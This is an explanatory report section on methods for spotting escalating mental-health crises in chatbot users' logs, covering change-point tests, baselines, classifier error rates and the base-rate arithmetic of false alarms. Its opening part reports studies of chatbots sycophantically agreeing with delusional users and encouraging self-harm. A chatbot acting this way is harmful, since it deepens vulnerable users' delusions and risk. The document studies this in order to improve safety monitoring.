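The test shows that the chatbot's earlier messages help to predict the user's later ones. Economists call this Granger causality, but despite the name it doesn't prove a cause, because a third factor could drive both. For example, a user who is becoming manic might write more and more delusional messages through the night, while the chatbot agrees with each one before the next arrives. The model's estimate of the chatbot's influence would then include some of the effect of the mania, which the log doesn't record.

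The labels may add to the problem. The language model that produced them was given each message together with the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made it more likely to label the user's next message delusional, which would look like the chatbot influencing the user. About a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not delusional according to most of the human raters, but the statistical model treats every label as correct.

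An experiment would settle what sustains delusions, but inducing them in people would be unethical, so researchers have tried substitutes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot and varies how strongly the chatbot favours agreement. More sycophancy causes more spiralling, even when the chatbot can state only true facts, because it can select the ones that support the user's belief. This establishes causation within the simulation and shows that the mechanism could work, but not how much it contributes in real people.

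*DelusionEval* (2026) instead gives current chatbots 677 real conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and the chatbots still show behaviours typical of such spirals. These replays can test how a chatbot responds to a history, including its own earlier messages, but the user's side is already fixed, so they can't show whether a better reply would have changed the user's mind. The evidence that a chatbot's past replies shape its later ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that they shape the user's beliefs. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulation directly supports the effect on later replies, since replacing one harmful reply with a calmer one improved those that followed.

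All 19 users in the study by Mehta and colleagues were cases, so nobody knows whether the logs of people who stayed well would yield the same four numbers. A couple who write fantasy stories with a chatbot might show an equally strong flywheel. If so, the pattern would reflect how chatbots keep a conversation coherent and would not indicate risk. At least 11 of the 19 mainly used GPT-4o or GPT-5, and newer models may have different half-lives. Mehta and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for diagnosis, population screening or automated enforcement.

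The half-lives are also measured in turns, which have no fixed length. Brooks averaged one exchange every three and a half minutes, so a half-life of 2.52 turns would have lasted about nine minutes for him. For the user who averaged 18 messages a day for nearly three years, it would be more than six hours. Within a conversation, the model treats a reply after one minute the same as a reply after a week. It also resets every running total to zero when a new conversation begins, so if a user opens a new thread each morning, nothing carries over from the day before.

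The results therefore don't describe the calm days between bursts or explain why a delusion returns after them. Moore and colleagues report that some of the same users spent weeks in a delusion. An influence that halves every few turns can't last that long unless something renews it. The user's memory could do that, as could a chatbot feature that carries notes between conversations. A model of whole episodes would need one decay measured in turns, for influence within a conversation, and another measured in hours or days, for what carries over to the next. Outside researchers won't be able to fit the second decay from the data that Mehta and colleagues plan to release, because the release will omit timestamps to protect the participants.

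## Change points in a person's baseline

Burst detection works best when flags arrive within hours of one another. A gradual increase can double a user's weekly flags without producing a burst, because the extra flags fall on many different days. Change-point methods test whether the user's usual rate has shifted and estimate when the shift happened.

### The cumulative-sum test

E. S. Page published the best-known method, the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM, in 1954 for use in industrial quality control. It keeps a single number S for each user and updates it after every count:

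S = max(0, previous S + count − k)

A week with more than k flags raises S, and a week with fewer lowers it. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. S can't fall below zero, so a long calm stretch doesn't hide a later rise.

To set k, the operator needs the user's baseline rate, r0, and the raised rate that the system should detect, r1:

k = (r1 − r0) / ln(r1/r0)

This value of k comes from modelling the flags as a Poisson process. For a count of x, the log-likelihood ratio of the raised rate to the baseline is x ln(r1/r0) − (r1 − r0). Dividing by ln(r1/r0) gives x − k, so S is a running total of the evidence for the raised rate. If r1 is twice r0, each unit of S doubles the odds in favour of the raised rate. With h = 5, the alarm therefore sounds once the recent flags are more than 32 times as probable at the raised rate as at the baseline.

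For the slow rise in log B, with r0 = 2.5 and r1 = 5, k is about 3.6.

| Week | Flags | Flags minus k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | Below zero | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.4 | 5.2 |

With h = 5, the test raises an alarm in week 7, two weeks before the fixed threshold of 10 does. No single week up to then looks alarming, but three moderately high weeks in a row are unlikely at the old rate. S was last at zero in week 4, so the estimated onset is week 5, which an analyst looking back would probably choose too.

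The novelist in log D has 15 flags every week. With this baseline and r1 = 30, k is about 21.6 and S stays at zero all year. If the novelist then had the two bad days of log C in a single week, that week's total would be 27 and S would reach 5.4, just enough for an alarm. But if the two days were split between consecutive weeks, each week would have 21 flags and S would stay at zero.

### Daily or weekly counts

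Counting by day avoids that problem and shortens the delay. Log C has a baseline of 0.36 flags a day, so k for a doubled rate is about 0.52. The first bad day has 6 flags, so S jumps from zero to about 5.5 and the alarm comes at the end of that day. If the system subtracts k at midnight and adds each flag as it arrives, the sixth flag triggers the alarm at 23:00 on Tuesday. This is four hours later than the alarm from Kleinberg's two-state model and 24 hours before the harm assumed for Wednesday night.

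With the same h, however, daily counts give more false alarms than weekly counts. If a user's flags follow a Poisson process at 2.5 a week, a weekly test with h = 5 raises a false alarm about once in four years. A daily test raises one about once in 19 months, because it has seven times as many chances to respond to a random cluster. To return to one false alarm in four years, the operator has to raise h to a little over 6. In log C, S then falls short of h on Tuesday, and the alarm comes with the second flag on Wednesday, at 15:00, which reduces the lead time from 24 hours to eight.

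The right bin size depends on the change the operator wants to find. Civitarese and Bettini (2026), in *X-BCD*, describe the same choice for sensor data from the homes of 17 patients with mild cognitive impairment. They warn that hourly data emphasise short-lived variation and sensor noise, while monthly averages can suppress slow or subtle changes. A chat monitor could run a daily test for acute crises and a weekly test for ramps, if each has its own h.

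### A running probability of change

CUSUM needs a chosen r1, and it gives an alarm rather than a probability. Ryan Adams and David MacKay offered an alternative in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). Their method tracks the run length, which is the time since the last change point. As *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) puts the rule in an application to forests, the run length can only grow by one at each step or return to zero. The program doesn't commit to one answer. It holds a probability for every possible run length and updates them all each day:

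1. For each run length, work out how probable today's count is, given the flags within that run.
2. Multiply by the probability that the run had yesterday, and by the chance that it continued.
3. Work out the probability that a new run has begun, using a broad guess about what its rate might be.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the user of log C has had a long calm run at 0.36 flags a day, and the operator expects a change about once in 100 days. Suppose also that the rate in a new run could be anything from near zero to several flags a day, with an average of one. If we model that rate with a gamma distribution, a common choice, the probability of x flags on the first day of a new run is (1/2)^(x+1).

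| Flags in one day | Probability at the old rate | Probability in a new run | Resulting probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | 12.5% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 6.3% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 3.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 1.6% | 82% |
| 6 | 0.0002% | 0.8% | 98% |

A graded result like this lets an operator respond mildly when the probability of a change is 40% and firmly when it is 98%. That probability still depends on guesses about how often changes occur and the range of new rates. If the operator expected a change only once in 1,000 days, four flags would give about 6% instead of 40%.

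The method also needs more storage than CUSUM, which keeps a single number. *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (2022) points out that the original algorithm keeps a probability for every run length up to the present. Adams and MacKay themselves suggested a simple remedy, which is to discard very improbable run lengths.

### Dividing up the whole log afterwards

An investigator with the finished log can use offline segmentation instead. The program compares ways of cutting the log into stretches with a constant flag rate and picks the one with the lowest total score. A stretch of n days with N flags scores N − N ln(N/n), which is low when one rate fits the whole stretch well. Each cut adds a fixed penalty, since otherwise the program would cut the log into single days. PELT (pruned exact linear time), a widely used algorithm, finds the best segmentation quickly by dropping candidate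 cuts as soon as they can no longer be part of it.

The last 28 calm days of log C have 10 flags, and the two bad days have 12. Treated as a single stretch, these 30 days have a misfit score of 28.8. A cut before the first bad day lowers the score by 18, to 10.8. That reduction is larger than a typical penalty, the logarithm of the number of days (about 3.4 here), so the program makes the cut.

Segmentation is less reliable for a gradual change, which has no single date. If segmentation is limited to one cut in log B, the best cut is between weeks 7 and 8, three weeks after the rise began and later than the CUSUM alarm. With more cuts, it approximates the slope as a series of steps, which do not correspond to separate events in the user's life.

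CUSUM and the Bayesian method suit live monitoring because they use only past data and need little computation per message. Segmentation suits later analysis, such as a company's review of a death or the labelling of old logs to test a detector. Quoting its accuracy as that of a live system would be a mistake.

### Scanning several window lengths

An operator doesn't know in advance whether an episode will last a day or a month, but can count flags over several windows at once, all ending now, with a separate limit for each. For a user with a baseline of 2.5 flags a week, the limits below are the lowest counts that chance alone would reach less than one time in 1,000.

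| Window | Flags expected | Limit | Log B | Log C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.36 | 4 | No alarm if the flags are spread evenly | Tuesday, 19:00 |
| 3 days | 1.1 | 6 | Week 9 or later | Tuesday, 23:00, or earlier |
| 7 days | 2.5 | 10 | Week 9 or earlier | Wednesday |
| 28 days | 10 | 22 | Week 8 | Wednesday |

The one-day window detects the crisis in log C first, and the 28-day window is among the first to detect the ramp in log B. No single window does well on both, but using several creates more chances for false alarms. With all four windows checked daily, this user would exceed one of the limits by chance on slightly less than one day a year. These days tend to cluster because the windows overlap, so there would be fewer separate false alarms. An operator who added ten more window lengths would have to raise all the limits.

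### Users without a baseline

All of these methods compare a user with their own past behavior, so they need a history that a new user doesn't have. *Forecasting the Onset of Depression With Limited Baseline Data Only* (Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2024) recommends at least 50 days of baseline for a related method that monitors mood ratings. It also tests two approaches for when only two to seven days are available. One uses only the person's own data, and the other combines them with data from other healthy people.

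In simulations with a small rise in negative mood, the program detected 58% of the rises within a month using two days of the person's own data, and 63% using the combined approach. With seven days of data, it detected 67% and 72%. When it knew the person's true baseline, it detected 99%. The combined approach therefore helps a little, but much less than a good baseline does. In every version, only 53% to 56% of people who had no rise went the month without a false alarm.

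For flags, the same idea gives a simple formula:

r0 = (a + N) / (b + n)

Here N is the number of flags the user has had in n weeks, while a and b are the numbers of flags and weeks used to represent a typical user. Suppose typical users average half a flag a week, and the operator gives that average the same weight as four weeks of the user's own data, so a = 2 and b = 4. After one week with 15 flags, the novelist's estimated baseline is 3.4, and another ordinary week would set off a CUSUM alarm. After nine weeks the estimate is high enough that 15 flags no longer raise S, so the novelist's ordinary weeks cause some false alarms at the start and none after that.

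Even an established baseline is uncertain when flags are rare. The four calm weeks of log B contain ten flags, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1.7 to 3.3 a week (one standard error either side of 2.5). If the true rate were 3.3, the test would count much of the user's normal behaviour as evidence of a rise.

Someone may also open an account in the middle of a crisis. Their first week is then a very poor baseline, and data borrowed from other users are safer than their own. For such users, detection has to rely mostly on checking single messages.

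### Baselines that absorb a slow rise

A system has to update the baseline at some point because people change, but if it updates too readily, it will treat a crisis as normal. If weekly flags rise in a straight line from 2.5 to 20 over 19 weeks, as assumed earlier for Adam Raine, CUSUM with a baseline fixed at 2.5 raises an alarm in the fifth week. If the system instead recalculates the baseline each week as the average of the previous four weeks, k rises with the flags. S then peaks at about 1.8 in the fifth week and returns to zero by the eighth, so the system never raises an alarm.

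Martin, Brook and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance component score test for multivariate change point detection* that if a baseline estimate includes days after a change, it moves toward the new level by a fraction of the shift equal to those days' share of the data. If four of 20 days come after the change, the estimate moves by a fifth of the shift. Their method avoids this bias by estimating the baseline only from days before each candidate change point. In most of their simulations, the gain from removing the bias outweighed the loss from using fewer days.

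After detecting a change, their procedure deletes the data from earlier days and starts again from the change point. That is reasonable for tracking someone's habits, but in a chat monitor it would make a crisis the new baseline.

A chat monitor could compute the baseline from a stretch that ended at least two or three months ago, and update it only when S has stayed near zero. After an alarm, it could keep the old baseline until a reviewer decides that the new level is lasting rather than an episode. A user whose long-term depression comes up every week would then trigger one alarm and one review instead of an alarm every month.

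A baseline can allow for regular variation. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, simulated mood ratings that depended on weekends and unpleasant events. When they adjusted for both, warnings of depression came up to 16 observations earlier, mostly when context had a strong influence and depression caused only a small change. But when they mislabelled up to 30% of the events, the adjusted methods raised false alarms sooner. Chat logs have reliable dates, so it is safe to adjust for weekends. Adjusting for bad days is riskier because they have to be guessed from the text.

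### Counts and shares

A monitor can track the number of flags or the share of messages with flags. In Adam Raine's case, the share may have stayed level while the number of flags rose about tenfold, because his use allegedly grew just as fast.

The alarm should depend on the number of messages expressing despair rather than their share of all messages, because safety depends on how often a person expresses despair and how often the chatbot has to respond to it. Twenty such messages a week are no less serious because the user also sent 2,000 about other things. Growing dependence on the chatbot may also be part of the problem, and dividing by the total number of messages hides it.

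The count of flags can rise with use because a classifier makes more mistakes when it processes more messages. Raine's alleged growth in use comes to about 1,850 extra chats a week. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, that growth would add about two flags a week, a small part of the alleged rise. At an error rate of 1%, it would add 18 or 19, enough to explain the whole rise, and one would expect the share of messages flagged to stay unchanged. The alleged suicide attempts and the high scores of many of the flags are evidence against this explanation in Raine's case, but a live system would have to check.

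The share therefore helps in interpreting an alarm. If the count rises and the share stays level, a reviewer or a stronger classifier should check whether the flags are genuine. If both rise, the subject of the conversations has changed, and mistakes are a less likely explanation. The share can also reveal a change that the count misses. If a user goes from 300 messages a week to 30 but still has three flags a week, the share rises from 1% to 10%, because the user has dropped most everyday uses but still expresses despair as often.

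### Moments of change in online posts

The closest thing to a test on text comes from social media research. *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) used 500 short timelines, containing 18,702 posts in total, each from a different user of the peer-support network TalkLife. Three annotators marked two kinds of change in mood. A "switch" is a sudden shift from positive to negative or the reverse, and an "escalation" is a gradual movement in either direction. This use of "escalation" is broader than an escalation episode because it includes runs of increasingly happy posts.

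People found the task hard. All three annotators agreed on 8% of the posts that any of them marked as part of a switch, and at least two agreed on 30%. For escalations, the figures were 19% and 50%. Scored against the majority's labels, the best model found 46% of the escalation posts, and 57% of the posts it labelled as escalations were correct. For switches, the figures were 26% and 40%. The model found 56% of the escalation peaks, but it still missed several posts that mentioned self-harm. It read each timeline in both directions, so these results apply to offline detection.

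Later work has had the same limitation. CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, runs a competition on such changes. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (2026) describes the fourth-place entry, which had a combined F1 of 0.572. (F1 averages the share of events found and the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (2026) reports a score of 0.372 for the fifteenth-place entry. The CUNY team found escalations easier to predict than switches. Their score for escalations rose from 0.585 to 0.714 when they adjusted the window of posts and let the model use posts after the one it was judging. A live system has no later posts, so it would lose some of that gain.

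Hills, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2023), in *Creation and evaluation of timelines for longitudinal user posts*, tested the Bayesian online method itself. They applied it to the number of posts each user made per day, ignoring the text, and checked whether its change points fell within five days of a change in mood. Their fairest test used 139 timelines from Reddit that other researchers had chosen by hand. (They had used the method to select the TalkLife timelines, which gave it an advantage there.)

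| Method, on Reddit | Share of alarms near a mood change | Share of mood changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, set to expect few changes | 81% | 5% |
| Bayesian, set to expect more changes | 71% | 11% |
| List of phrases about suicide risk | 70% | 63% |
| An alarm every day | 11% | 100% |

When the posting rate changed, the user's mood had usually changed too, but most mood changes occurred without a change in posting rate. The phrase list found far more mood changes, with nearly the same precision as the second setting. This supports running change-point tests on flags rather than on message volume. Hills and colleagues wanted to choose posts worth annotating, so missing most mood changes mattered less to them than it would to a safety team.

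### Phone data and mood ratings

Psychiatric researchers have tried change detection on data that phones collect automatically. Martin and colleagues used location and call records from 41 adolescents and young adults with unstable moods. They ran four methods as if the data were arriving live, starting with a seven-day baseline and looking for changes within roughly the past week. Their own method found 99 change points, while CUSUM and the two others found between 31 and 33 each. Any two methods agreed on the dates of only 2% to 15% of their change points. Nobody had recorded when these patients' conditions really changed, so the study can't show which method was right. The researchers also say they tested repeatedly at the usual 5% level, which probably inflated the totals.

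Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, had reliable dates for episodes. Clinicians interviewed 28 patients every two weeks for about a year, which covered 10,213 days, 26 depressive episodes and 20 manic or hypomanic ones. The researchers monitored how many places each patient visited, how often they moved between places and how long they stayed. The goal was to detect half of the episodes while raising no alarm on 95% of the healthy days. No measure achieved both, even after the researchers tuned the settings on the same data. An older study of mood scores in bipolar disorder, *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes*, had concluded more hopefully that alarms can usually precede an episode.

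Both bipolar studies used control charts, as does the most encouraging work, on relapse in depression. A control chart smooths a person's ratings and raises an alarm when the result crosses a personal limit. In the usual version, each day's smoothed value is

z = 0.1 × today's rating + 0.9 × yesterday's z

and the limit depends on the mean and spread of the ratings in a baseline period. Like CUSUM, the chart accumulates small, persistent shifts.

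*Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* (Smit and Snippe, 2023) followed 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. Participants rated their restlessness five times a day for four months, and the first 28 days served as the baseline. A rise above baseline triggered an alarm for 15 of the 22 people whose depression returned and for 5 of the 19 who stayed well. For ten of the 15, the alarm came at least a month before the relapse.

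Evelien Snippe and colleagues tried other signals from the same trial in *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023):

| Signal | Alarm before relapse | Alarm in people who stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| Restlessness | 14 of 22 | 5 of 19 |
| Repetitive negative thinking | 18 of 22 | 8 of 19 |
| Stress, irritation and restlessness | 10 of 22 | 2 of 19 |

The choice of signal matters as much as the choice of test. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* shows this in one patient, who relapsed around day 127 of a 239-day record. The chart for restlessness crossed its limit on day 51. The chart for feeling "down" crossed its limit briefly around days 92 and 126, but was above it most of the time only after day 139. By analogy, a chat monitor that tracked only statements of despair might react later than one that also tracked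 agitation or sleepless nights.

Several features of the trial limit how far its results apply to chat logs. Smit and Snippe excluded people with less than six weeks of data before their relapse, so they did not test the method on the fastest relapses. Participants were already tapering during the baseline month, so their symptoms may already have been rising. More than half of them relapsed, a far higher rate than among ordinary chatbot users, so a larger share of alarms would be false in a general population. Snippe and colleagues also found that the results did not hold with fewer ratings per day. Chat logs are less regular than the trial's scheduled ratings, since a user may write nothing for a week.

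None of these studies tested a detector on chatbot logs. Hills and colleagues came closest by running an online change-point method on the timing of people's own writing. Their Reddit timelines averaged about 22 posts over two months, while the 19 people who reported harm from chatbots averaged roughly 20,600 messages each. Denser logs should make a change easier to date, but posts and mood ratings cannot show whether the changes found would be the dangerous ones.

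## How often the alarms are wrong

Tests for bursts and change points count every flag as a real sign of risk, but classifiers make mistakes. Researchers have measured those mistakes on single messages and single conversations, whereas a monitoring system has to identify people in crisis. How often its alarms are wrong also depends on how rare crises are.

### Errors on single messages

Moore and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply their 28 codes to the logs. For most codes, a score of at least 7 out of 10 counted as a match. They raised the cut-off to 9 for codes about self-harm and violence and for a few others. A higher cut-off produces fewer wrong flags but misses more messages.

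To check the results, they took 20 messages for each code, 10 that the model had flagged and 10 at random, for a total of 560. Three researchers judged each message without seeing the model's answer. Like the model, they had a description of the code and the three preceding messages. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of the messages. Some agreement happens by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. Chance alone would have produced 48.9% agreement here, so

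kappa = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The exact value is 0.566, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers' agreement with one another was only 0.613 on a similar measure, and all three agreed on 74% of the messages. The majority's answer is therefore an uncertain standard too.

How the researchers chose the messages affects the results. In the table, sensitivity is the share of real cases the model flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

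| Sample | Real cases | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 560 messages | 34% | 96% | 61% |
| The 280 random messages | 9% | 76% | 39% |

In the random half, which is closer to what a monitoring system would process, the model found 19 of 25 real cases and raised 30 wrong flags. Precision also varied by code, with nine of ten flags right for a user's isolation but only three of ten for a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

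Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, because these topics are sensitive. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal flags (85%) and 82 of 133 violent ones (62%). These figures measure only precision, since the researchers did not read the messages the model had not flagged. The ten random messages for each code are too few to show how many cases the model missed, when suicidal statements occur once in several thousand messages. The logs also came from people who had reported harm. Precision would probably be lower among ordinary users, because real cases are rarer among them.

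Role-play and fiction cause many of the wrong flags. Moore and colleagues repeatedly revised their instructions to help the model separate role-play from sincere statements, but it still made mistakes. In one case, the model and one of the three researchers counted a chatbot's talk of blowing up "fake worlds for fun" as encouraging violence. Euphemisms cause missed cases, because a user can express suicidal thoughts without any of the usual words. The written descriptions also exclude past intentions. That is reasonable for coding messages, but a monitoring system should count a statement that the user had planned suicide the night before.

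Moore and colleagues warn against using the codes to classify logs as delusional or not. They recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review, and say that accurate live monitoring without many false alarms "remains a challenge".

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-injury. The chatbot is supposed to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier monitors the user's messages and triggers a banner with the same kind of help. In the classifier, a fast model first picks out any message that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks it.

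For the audit, another language model, called the judge, evaluated each conversation four times. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
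| Left for clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |

The classifier therefore missed at least 80 conversations with real signs of risk. The chatbot offered crisis resources anyway in 77 of them, but not in the other three, which were all about self-injury. One of those three users received a hotline number two conversations later, and another received crisis resources both a week before and three days after. A system that follows people over time could have flagged these two users from their other conversations.

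The audit doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity, because the clinicians did not review the 456 conversations it flagged. If all 456 were real, the classifier found 85% of the known cases (456 of 536), and if only half were, it found 74%. Any cases that both the classifier and the judge missed would lower both figures.

The clinicians confirmed 16% of the conversations they reviewed from September and 51% of those from December. The researchers had tightened the rule because the September version produced more false positives than the clinicians could review. Of the 576 conversations flagged in September, 40% were flagged by only one of the four runs, so the same model with the same instructions often gave different answers about the same text.

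Clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the automatic results. They found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. Under the December rule, the judge had flagged all six and five of the other 594. Its specificity, the share of conversations without these signs that it did not flag, was 99.2%, but only 6 of its 11 flags were correct. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flagged, is uncertain because there were only six, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

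Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and the audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data. It also scored each conversation separately, so it can't show how soon a system would have detected that a person was getting worse.

### From messages to people

A classifier can make many mistakes about individual messages and still be useful for judging people, as long as the mistakes are independent of one another. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and a user sends 100 harmless messages a week. The chance of at least one wrong flag in a week is about 10%, but the chance of three or more is only 0.015%. Suppose another user sends ten messages that express real risk, and the classifier has only a 50% chance of flagging each one. The chance that it flags at least three is still about 95%. A rule that requires three flags would work well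 for both users.

The rule works less well for heavy users. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages a week has an 8% chance of three or more wrong flags.

Mistakes that come from a user's style or subject don't average out in this way. If the errors on any two of a user's messages have a correlation of ρ, then n messages provide only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 1,000 messages are worth about 20, and an endless log would be worth no more than that. The novelist in log D is an example. If the classifier mistakes 15% of the novelist's messages for real despair, 100 messages a week will produce about 15 wrong flags every week. A longer log would only make the error look more certain.

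Comparing a novelist with their own baseline removes the constant part of the error, but not error that begins on a particular date. If a user who normally asks about recipes starts a dark novel in March, the number of flags will jump. A change-point test could date that jump correctly and still raise a false alarm. But a system can't simply ignore fiction, because one person whose logs Moore and colleagues studied began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

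Missed messages can also cluster in one person's log. An Ash user had a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of risk. When the user wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages, although the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources. In a log like this, the number of flags could stay near zero before and during a crisis, no matter how much the user wrote.

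Running a model several times reduces its random errors, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as the times of day the user writes or a fuller summary of the log.

### The arithmetic of rare events

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users and messages show possible signs of three kinds of trouble.

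| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Some users appear in more than one row.

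OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. Because the rates are so low, even a few false alarms per 10,000 users can greatly affect them. The estimate for psychosis and mania is 0.07% of users, or 7 in 10,000. If the system wrongly flagged 3 users in 10,000, 3 of those 7 would be errors.

The number of weekly users has grown since OpenAI made these estimates, reaching 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and 1.2 billion in September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Applying the older percentages to the newer total assumes that the share of users in trouble has stayed the same.

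Suppose a detector checks every user once a week for signs of psychosis or mania, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%.

1. Of 1.2 billion users, 0.07% are affected, which is 840,000 people. The detector finds 672,000 of them.
2. The other 1,199,160,000 users are unaffected. The detector raises a false alarm for 1% of them, or about 12 million people.
3. The share of alarms that are right is 672,000 out of about 12.7 million, or 5.3%.

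In general, if p is the share of users affected, s the sensitivity and f the share of unaffected users with a false alarm, then

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Precision doesn't depend on the number of users. With 900 million users, it would still be 5.3%, but there would be 9 million false alarms a week instead of 12 million. Reviewing each of the 12.7 million weekly alarms for five minutes would take about 26,000 full-time reviewers.

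A user flagged by such an alarm has a 5.3% chance of being affected, about 76 times the average. That may justify a gentler reply from the chatbot, but reporting the user to someone else could do harm if the alarm is wrong.

Raising the sensitivity barely improves precision. A detector that found every affected user would still be right only 6.5% of the time. Reducing false alarms makes far more difference:

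| Unaffected users with a false alarm each week | False alarms a week | Precision, psychosis or mania | Precision, suicidal planning | Chance of a false alarm within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 million | 5% | 11% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 1.2 million | 36% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 120,000 | 85% | 92% | 0.5% |

The last column is the chance that an unaffected user has at least one false alarm in 52 weeks. At 1% a week, it is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. This assumes that each week is independent, which isn't true of the novelist's log. If instead 2% of users wrote in a way that caused a false alarm every other week, and nobody else ever had one, the weekly rate would still be 1%. But only 2% of users would have a false alarm during the year, and each of them would have about 26. A company that knew only its weekly rate couldn't tell whether its false alarms were spread across all users or concentrated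 in a few. Comparing users with their own baselines could remove most of the false alarms if they were concentrated, but would do little if they were spread out.

A detector with the same error rates will have a larger share of false alarms in a product where the risk is rarer. In the random sample from Ash, where 1% of conversations contained signs of risk, just over half of the judge's flags were right. If a test with the same error rates screened ChatGPT's users for suicidal planning, which affects 0.15% of them in a week, only about 15% of its alarms would be right. That figure is uncertain because the estimate of the judge's specificity is based on only five false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for specificity is 98.1% to 99.7%, which means that anywhere from 7% to 33% of the alarms could be right.

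A second check can help considerably. Suppose it confirms 90% of the first detector's correct alarms and only 5% of its false ones. Together they would find 72% of affected users instead of 80%, but weekly alarms would fall from 12.7 million to 1.2 million, and half of those would be correct. This works only if the second check is good at recognising the first detector's mistakes. If the second check were a language model that also misclassified fiction as confession, it would confirm the false alarm about the novelist every time.

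### How to score a detector

The natural measures for a monitoring system are the share of episodes it finds, its detection delay, and the number of false alarms per user-year, which is one user monitored for one year. None of them is enough alone. A detector that raised an alarm for everyone every day would find every episode with almost no delay. Suppose two detectors run for a year on the logs of 1,000 people, who have 20 episodes between them:

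| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes found | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Median detection delay | 3 days | 1 day |
| False alarms | 50 | 500 |
| False alarms per user-year | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 24% | 3.5% |

Detector A is probably better when risk builds slowly, say over two months, because a three-day delay then matters little. But that delay makes it useless for a crisis that develops within hours. Detector B might be worth using there despite its false alarms, if the response to them is mild. An evaluation should therefore report results for slow and fast episodes separately.

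Counting false alarms per user-year also makes different tests easier to compare. The fixed weekly threshold raises 52 a year for the novelist in log D. The weekly cumulative-sum test, for a user with 2.5 random flags a week, raises about one every four years, or 0.25 per user-year. If all 1.2 billion users had flags at that rate, the test would raise almost 6 million false alarms a week. Most users presumably have far fewer flags, so the real number should be lower, but an operator would have to measure it.

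Some scoring choices can make a detector look better than it is. If the median delay includes only the episodes the detector found, missing the hardest ones may make the detector look faster. Reporting the share of all episodes found within one hour, one day and one week of onset avoids this problem. Alarms with a negative lead time should be counted separately. The rules should also state whether five alarms in one evening count as one or five.

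Accuracy per message is a poor substitute for these measures. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a program that never flags anything is 99.95% accurate. In the 280 random messages that Moore and colleagues checked, their model classified about 87% correctly, but a program that flagged none of them would have classified about 91% correctly.

Sensitivity per message can mislead too, because some people in crisis send far more messages than others. Suppose one person sends 100 messages about suicide and nine others send one each. A detector that finds only the first person's messages has found 92% of the messages but only 10% of the people. Sensitivity per message also doesn't show how late the detector is. If someone sends 50 risky messages over a week and the detector misses only the first ten, its sensitivity is 80%, but those ten may have been sent over the first four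 days.

### Labelled data for a proper test

A proper test needs whole logs with timestamps, and labels that mark when each episode began, peaked and ended. Some of the dates should come from clinical notes or interviews, because if analysts dated episodes from the flags alone, the test would mostly show whether the detector's output matched its own input. At least two people should label each log separately.

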